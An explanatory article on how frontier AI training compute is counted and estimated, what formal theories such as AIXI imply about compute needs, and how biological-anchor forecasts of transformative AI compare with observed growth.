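# The compute requirements of frontier AI training and the limits on meeting them

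## What is training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini takes so many operations that the count has more than 25 digits, and only a few organisations own or can rent enough machines to do this in a reasonable time. How much compute these models need and who can supply it therefore depend on chips, electricity and money as much as on computer science.

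Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. The counting method behind such figures is simple enough to do by hand but has a few pitfalls.

### The arithmetic of one training step

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text.

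Each training step begins with a forward pass. The computer runs a batch of text through the layers, predicts each next token, and measures the error, which is how far the predictions were from the actual tokens. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A run may repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times.

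The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For example, a layer that turns 1,000 incoming numbers into 1,000 outgoing ones has one parameter for each pairing, or a million in all. For every token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which is one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which is needed to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the backward pass needs this result to continue to that layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which gives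 4 FLOP per parameter per token for the two together. Adjusting the parameters adds very little because it happens only once per batch, and a batch for a large model can hold a million tokens or more.

Adding 2 and 4 gives the rule that almost everyone in the field uses:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set it out for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, is the standard worked case. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, the model had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

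6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a 3 followed by 23 more digits. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about ten million years to do that many. Epoch AI estimates that training a later model, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much.

The rule's largest omission is attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the earlier ones. Part of the arithmetic for attention depends on the length of the text, not on the number of parameters. The GPT-3 calculation leaves attention out because it typically came to less than 10% of the total. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the share added by the length-dependent part is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). For a model 12,000 numbers wide that processes 2,000 tokens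 at a time, this adds a little over 1%. With passages of 100,000 tokens, the same model would need about 70% more arithmetic than the rule predicts, unless it used a form of attention that requires less. Some recent work, such as *ScAn-Bench* (2026), therefore keeps the factor of 6 and adds terms for text length.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count towards training compute. Each mixture-of-experts layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other blocks do no arithmetic for that token. Trinity Large, an open model, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, therefore calculates the model's training compute as 6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion training tokens, or 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all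 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

### Speed, utilisation and the H100-equivalent

FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. The two are easy to confuse, especially in some older papers, which measure amounts in "petaflop/s-days". One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s completes in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them to train. Published counts can also differ by a factor of two, because chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, which some software counts as one operation and most chip specifications count as two. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) warns that FLOP figures are "never directly measured, but always estimated", and that practice varies widely from paper to paper.

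The peak speed that chip makers advertise depends on the number format. For Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise. But a FLOP count usually ignores the format, so an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each add one to the total.

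No training run reaches its chips' peak performance, because data has to travel between each chip's memory and its arithmetic units and from one chip to another, and some of the work doesn't divide neatly into parallel pieces. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes to useful training arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. GPT-3's training reached only about 25%.

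A utilisation figure lets us convert an amount of computation into training time. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. At that rate, GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 9,200 chip-days, or nine days on a thousand chips.

Large fleets mix several kinds of chip, so analysts usually add them up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Amazon's Trainium2, with a peak of 1,299 trillion FLOP/s, is about two-thirds of an H100.

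This unit measures only arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. A chip can run far below its peak if it has to wait for data from memory. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. If each parameter takes up one byte and requires 2 FLOP per token, a chip that handles one token at a time performs under 7 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of one percent of its peak. To come near the peak, it has to apply each parameter it reads to about 300 tokens at once. Training does this easily because the whole text is available from the start, but writing an answer for one user does not, because each new token depends on the one before.

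H100-equivalents also leave out networking. An H100 can exchange 450 gigabytes a second with the other chips in its group of eight, but only about 50 with chips outside it, and two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ a great deal in how well their chips work together. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run models on long, self-directed tasks grew by that factor, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times. H100-equivalents are a reasonable measure of a fleet's capacity for pretraining, but a poor measure of how much work it can do with finished models.

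### What the count includes

Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only the forward pass. This takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a third of the training rate. GPT-3 would have had to process 900 billion tokens for its users before inference used as much compute as its training.

Between pretraining and release, most developers now add a reinforcement learning (RL) stage, in which the model attempts problems and the computer adjusts the model's parameters according to how well it did. The compute count differs from pretraining because the model first has to generate the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generating an attempt. Many methods then run the attempt through a second, reference copy of the model, which takes another 2. Learning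 from the attempt takes the usual 6. The total is 10 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 without the reference copy.

The number of tokens also grows quickly, since the model usually tries each problem several times. Sixteen attempts at one problem, each 10,000 tokens long, at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, take as much compute as pretraining on about 270,000 tokens of text. RL can also occupy chips for longer than you would expect from its FLOP count, because generating attempts token by token leaves arithmetic units idle unless the developer runs a great many attempts in parallel.

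Researchers have not settled how much of the training compute should go to RL. Shen and colleagues trained small models to play chess and compared ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between RL and the rest of training. For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. These percentages may not carry over to frontier systems, because the model was tiny and chess is a narrow domain, but they are a good reason to check which stages a published compute figure covers. Epoch AI's database, for example, records compute for fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) separately from the main total.

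Even a count that includes every stage of training covers only the final run, which produces the released model. It leaves out the earlier experiments and discarded models, which also use a substantial amount of compute. Media reports summarised in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. Without those earlier experiments, an organisation with the resources for a single frontier run probably couldn't work out how to do it.

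### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

OpenAI published everything needed to calculate GPT-3's training compute. Leading developers have since disclosed much less. Epoch AI lists models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and in the mid-2025 version, none of the compute figures for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google came from a count of parameters and tokens, so outsiders had to derive them by other methods.

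Where a developer does reveal the size of the model and the amount of data, the rule of 6 settles the matter, and Epoch AI prefers it for that reason. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an example. The alternative is to start from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation**

Epoch AI applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying 2,500 V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

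Two of those inputs, utilisation and number format, are guesses. The guess about utilisation adds limited error, since the plausible range is only 30–50%. The guess about number format can add more. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on a single V100 but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

For the models people most want to know about, even the chips used and the length of the training run tend to be known only from second-hand reports. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, relies on such reports. Sometimes the only clue is the cost of training. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

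When they have no other information, analysts estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they plot scores against compute for models whose compute is known and fit a curve. They then find the compute at which the curve matches the model's score, and take the median across many benchmarks as the estimate. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known compute values and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third below the true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave more than four times the true value.

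An overestimate is expected here because training methods improve. An efficient model scores as well as an older one that used far more compute, so the curve gives too high a figure for it. The method does not work for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because part of their score comes from extra inference. Epoch AI does not apply it to them. Researchers also cannot use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves based on those scores.

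Epoch AI gives each of its figures one of three grades. "Confident" means there is a 90% probability that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" means within a factor of 31. The range for a speculative estimate therefore spans nearly a thousandfold. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, however, so a factor of 31 is about two years of growth and a factor of 3 is about eight months. Errors of that size have little effect on a trend that has covered a factor of 10,000 since 2020, but they make it unwise to say which of two rival models took more compute to train if both were released around the same time by companies that disclose nothing.

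## How much computation do formal theories of general intelligence demand?

Compute estimates for existing models leave open how much computation general intelligence requires. One way to approach that question is to define an ideally intelligent agent mathematically, with no limit on its computing power, and then work out how much computation it would take to run or approximate it. The best-developed theory of this kind begins with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Marcus Hutter later extended it from prediction to action in an agent called AIXI.

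### Prediction with every possible program

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the sequence so far on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. After 01010101, one hypothesis is a program that prints "01" forever, another is a program that prints "01" four times and then only zeros, and infinitely many others also fit.

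A program l bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more. As each symbol arrives, the method discards the programs that would have printed a different one and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that either fit the data or don't. The probability of any next symbol is the combined weight of the programs that would print it. If only two programs remained, a 10-bit one that prints 0 next and a 15-bit one that prints 1, the first would have 32 times the weight of the second, so the method would give 0 a probability of 97%.

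As a formula, the weight of a sequence x is

**M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x**

and the probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa) / M(x).

The method learns from very little data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the shortest program behind a stream of bits is N bits long, the method makes fewer than N errors and then predicts the rest perfectly. Each time it gets a bit wrong, it discards the programs that were also wrong, which held at least half the remaining weight. The correct program starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴺ, so the total can halve only about N times before only that program is left. When the source is partly random, perfect prediction is impossible, but the method's average error per symbol still approaches that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities (*Toward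 a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, 2026).

### From prediction to action

AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and return observations and rewards, so each program is a complete simulated environment. AIXI weights these programs by length and discards the ones that its experience contradicts, as in Solomonoff induction. It then goes through every possible series of actions and responses up to a fixed horizon, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line, which in simplified notation is:

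**aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q)**

Here aₖ is the action in cycle k, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards from cycle k to the last cycle, m. Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that could follow. The final Σ sums over every program q that fits the past and would produce that future.

Planning of this kind leads an agent to gather information without being told separately to explore. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a test problem called Tiger, in which one door hides a tiger (−100 points) and another a pot of gold (+10). The agent can listen for the tiger, which deducts 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. An agent that has learned these rules expects to lose 45 points if it opens a door at random, and 6.5 if it opens one after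 listening once. After two reports that agree, it is 97% sure where the tiger is and expects to gain about 6.7 points by opening the other door, which is more than the points deducted for listening.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. In any single environment, another agent may do better. For example, an ordinary chess program would win its first few games against AIXI, because AIXI starts without knowing the rules.

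AIXI is also optimal only in how well it uses its experience, and its definition sets no limit on computation. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) illustrates this with RSA encryption, which an attacker can break by finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A program that tries every possible factor is short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn how to decrypt messages, but running that program on a real computer would take far too long to be practical.

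No computer, however fast, can run AIXI itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces this to the halting problem, the fact that no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. A short program that has printed nothing after a trillion steps may still print something, and because shorter programs get more weight, its output could reverse the forecast. A computer's forecasts will approach the ideal ones as it runs more programs for longer, but it can never compute how close they are.

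### The price of a computable version

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each one t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it has a mathematical proof that they never overestimate. It finds these proofs in advance by generating every string of a set length and checking which ones are valid proofs. For each decision, it then runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

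Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by this measure, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. There are 2ˡ programs of length l, so each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. The proof search happens only once but takes even more steps, on the order of p² × 2ᵖ for proofs of p bits, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXItl excludes any program without a short enough proof, even a good one.

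Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 2⁸⁹. At one operation per program, that would be enough to go through 2ˡ programs for a length l of up to about 89 bits, or eleven characters of ordinary text, roughly the length of `print('hi')`. Ten times more compute would add only 3.3 bits, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. The 1,600-fold increase in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would have added less than 11 bits. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each further character will take about three and a half years.

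One operation is also far too few to run a program. At a million operations per program, the length limit falls to 69 bits, and AIXItl would have to use the whole budget again for every decision. The proof search alone would use up the budget once proofs reached about 76 bits.

These lengths depend on the programming language. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) explains that a universal machine can imitate any other machine if a fixed prefix that acts as a translator comes before the program. Theorists usually ignore the translator because its length is constant, but a translator of a few hundred bits is much longer than anything an 89-bit search could reach. Changing the language therefore changes which programs a search can reach, but the computation required still doubles with every additional bit.

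Physics rules out going much further by brute force. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If a search erased one bit per program, going through all 256-bit programs (32 characters) would take more than a trillion times the energy the Sun gives off in its lifetime. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this energy use, but it would still need 2²⁵⁶ steps.

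Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also relies on proofs, rewriting its own code whenever it proves that the change would be an improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. We can't tell from the design how long a useful proof would take to find, so it gives no compute estimate either.

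The enormous compute requirements come from blind search, not from the length of the programs. A trained neural network is also a program, and GPT-3's parameters alone take up about 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Training found them with about 3 × 10²³ operations, because the backward pass makes it unnecessary to list the alternatives. However, training does not guarantee finding the best program, or even a good one.

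### Approximations that run

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI by replacing both of its computationally demanding parts. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with prediction trees, which forecast each bit from a limited number of recent ones. There are 458,330 such trees with up to five levels of branching, and each further level roughly squares the number. But the trees share branches, so a method called context tree weighting can calculate the exact weighted average of all their forecasts by updating one node per level.

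For planning, they replaced the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. This greatly reduces the computation needed even in a simple game. Their version of Pacman has 4 actions and 65,536 possible observations at each step, so an exhaustive search five steps ahead would cover about 2⁹⁰ futures, more than twice the number of operations in Grok 4's training.

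They tested the agent on nine small problems, including mazes, two versions of Tiger, tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker, and Pacman with a partial view of the maze. According to Hutter, the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. But the agent is no longer universal. Its trees can't capture a rule that depends on anything before their window of recent bits, it plans only a fixed distance ahead, and it sometimes has to explore by a rule of thumb.

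Grau-Moya and colleagues kept the universal predictor as their target and trained neural networks to imitate it. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the outputs in sequences of up to 256 symbols. They proved that the statistics of such data converge to those of a Solomonoff predictor with the same limits on program length and running time. A network large enough to represent that predictor would therefore learn it if training produced the right weights.

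Larger networks made better predictions. On a simpler kind of sequence, for which a best possible predictor exists, the largest transformer matched that predictor. On the program outputs, the networks beat a baseline calculated from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw, but the baseline was loose. Nobody can compute the true Solomonoff predictions, so we don't know how far the networks were from the ideal.

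The transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. A predictor that had found the underlying program could keep running it, so the failure might mean that the transformers had not found it. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests a less serious cause. These transformers used a fixed label for each position in the sequence, and no label above 256 appeared in training.

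The experiment also gives a rough idea of what universal prediction would require of a network. By a naive estimate, a network would need s layers to reproduce s steps of a program, and enough width to represent many programs in parallel. Transformers can sometimes learn shortcuts that need far fewer layers, and a model can perform more sequential steps by writing out its reasoning, but it is unclear how much either helps with arbitrary programs.

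### Pretraining as universal compression

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, use such results to argue that current methods might scale beyond human-level AI. Their argument depends on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4, a compression program can store that token in 2 bits, and if the probability is 1/2, it needs 1 bit. Pretraining minimises the number of bits needed. Solomonoff's predictor is the limiting case, because its compressed file is longer than that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program.

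On this view, pretraining on internet-scale data approximates universal compression under limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. Genewein and colleagues add that the predictor can in principle handle most of what AIXI does. Developers would then have to add planning and decision-making, for example by letting the model search through options before it answers.

The paper describes its arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. They depend on the network being able to represent a good enough predictor and on the training method being able to find it. Today's models still struggle with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. The paper also acknowledges that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. On compute,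 it cautions that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains. It adds that even in chess, progress came from more efficient search, not just more search.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction and calls for systems that build explicit symbolic models. Its own test of program search indicates how small such searches still are. The test allowed descriptions of up to 26 bits in a language limited to four families of binary patterns.

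This dispute has limited relevance to compute budgets because, even if pretraining does approximate universal compression, the theory doesn't specify how much closer a run ten times larger would come to the ideal. Researchers estimate that improvement using scaling laws, which they fit to measurements of real models.

### Why the theory gives no hardware budget

The theory can bound how many errors an ideal learner makes before it understands its environment, and no agent on any hardware can exceed AIXI's average score. Neither result determines how much compute a particular level of ability requires.

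Suppose that a 1,000-bit program could match a human expert at t steps per decision. AIXItl, which has to search for that program, would need about 10³⁰¹ times as many steps for every decision. A practical training method would presumably need more computation than running the known program and less than AIXItl, but the theory doesn't narrow the range. It doesn't provide the inputs for the calculation either, since nobody knows t for such a program, and no general algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task. Hutter wrote that AIXI reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", and a hardware budget depends on the answers to those questions.

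## Can the brain or evolution tell us how much training is needed?

The human brain is a general intelligence that runs on a finite amount of hardware, so some forecasters have tried to use biology to estimate training requirements that we cannot derive from formal theory. The best-known attempt, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), starts with a biological quantity, such as the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, converts it to training FLOP, and estimates when a developer could afford that much.

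Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that could raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in less than four years.

### How fast is a brain?

Most of Cotra's anchors depend on an estimate of the brain's computing speed. She took hers from a companion study. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating that speed and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts.

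Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and twice a second. That makes about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this range also covers learning, and that the brain's other signalling processes would add little.

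The other methods are mainly checks. One takes a part of the nervous system that software can already imitate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the compute that software needs to the size of the whole brain. Another uses the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, starts from how much information the brain can move around.

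In "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?", Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, and stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on how much is required.

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes ample memory, and at one byte per synapse, even 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. The estimate also covers only running a brain-like system, and training one takes far more compute.

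### Six anchors

Cotra estimated training compute from biology in six ways. The figures below are the medians in her report and assume the methods available in 2020.

| Anchor | Biological starting point | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
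| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s and the size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

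The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4's training took about 500 times that. Cotra never expected 10²⁴ to be enough, though, because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. People also start with abilities that evolution built in, such as an intuitive grasp of faces and solid objects. So she raised the estimate a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. Finally, she discounted the lowest values, because if a run costing a few million dollars could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it by 2020. This moved the median up to 10²⁸.

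The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the brain's speed, to allow for designs less efficient than nature's. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, Cotra gives such a model about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training then takes:

**training compute = model's FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples**

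She estimated the number of examples as 1,700 × parameters^0.8, based on how data needs had grown with model size in earlier work. For this model, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples.

The seconds per example are what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model has to run before feedback can show whether it did better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, this takes about a second. When it runs a business, it might take years. With a medium horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives:

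10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's own median is lower, at 3 × 10³⁴, because she combined probability distributions for the inputs instead of multiplying single values.

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It could be long if transformative AI has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better. But developers could shorten the horizon by training a model to imitate experts, rewarding steps that people already know to be useful, or breaking a long task into short ones. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. In a simple calculation, Cotra assigned a fixed share of the data to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the rest to the next shortest, and so on up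 to 32 years. The average horizon was 4.4 years with a share of 20%, and 15 minutes with a share of 80%.

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the long horizon but cut the number of parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could design such a network soon. She also noted that the anchor implies a model that could learn new video games as quickly as a person would cost under $3 million to train, yet nobody had trained one.

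Nematodes, a group of tiny worms, account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, and at 10,000 FLOP/s each they perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, slightly more than all living people together. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is the figure in Cotra's report, although some later accounts give 10⁴⁵. Repeating evolution on a computer could take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, because the estimate counts only the animals' nervous systems and their surroundings would have to be simulated as well.

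### When would a developer be able to afford it?

The date depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a run in 2025, enough for about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From then on, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest economy, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

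Together, these inputs multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would be attainable around 2045, or a few years later once the cap on spending takes effect. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, across all the anchors, Cotra's best-guess model gave a 46% chance that the compute would be attainable by 2050. The model gave about an 8% chance for 2030. Her overall median for transformative AI was also 2050.

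Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament were more cautious still. Their median inputs brought the chance for 2050 down to about 20%.

### What the forecast got wrong

Progress since then has been much faster. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looks for the cause using a 2025 study by John Crox, who checked the inputs of a successor to Cotra's model.

That successor, presented in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), adds the work AI can do before it matches people at everything. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI that can perform all cognitive tasks (AGI) takes 10,000 times more effective compute than training one that could readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. In the model, as developers cross that gap, AI takes over a growing share of research and attracts more investment, so each further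 step comes sooner. This feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that effective compute was growing about 10.7 times a year, compared with the forecast of 3.6 times a year that Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 140,000 and the second by 600. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of rising by the 30% in the forecasts. Physical compute accounts for only a small part, since it grew 3.6 times a year and the forecasts imply about 2.8.

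Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something that nobody has built. Alexander thinks the error arose because image recognition was by then an easy task with few big gains left. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of progress, all three- or fourfold a year.

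The growth rate alone moves the date for reaching Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, the medium-horizon one, to about 2030. Five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year make Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The medium-horizon anchor is about 250,000 times higher, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close that gap a little over five years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025. By the same conversion, Grok 4 was already about ten times above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP, yet economic growth has come nowhere near 20%. Even allowing for slow adoption, this suggests that the lifetime anchor is too low.

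Crox's update of Davidson's model also gives a date of about 2030, based on both measured growth and a lower compute requirement. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP (with 2022 algorithms). Crox made this cut because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold more effective compute, so systems already at 2.5% have much less far to go than Davidson had thought. Crox calls the lower requirement the more debatable of the two changes, and the 2.5% is hard to check.

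The forecasts also differ in what they predict. A model could do every cognitive task for years before the world economy grew by 20% a year, so 2050 might still be a reasonable date for transformative AI as Cotra defined it.

### Do the anchors measure anything relevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method itself. He saw no reason why AI should need as much computation as brains or evolution used, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if deep learning could not succeed until the 2050s, people would find something better before then.

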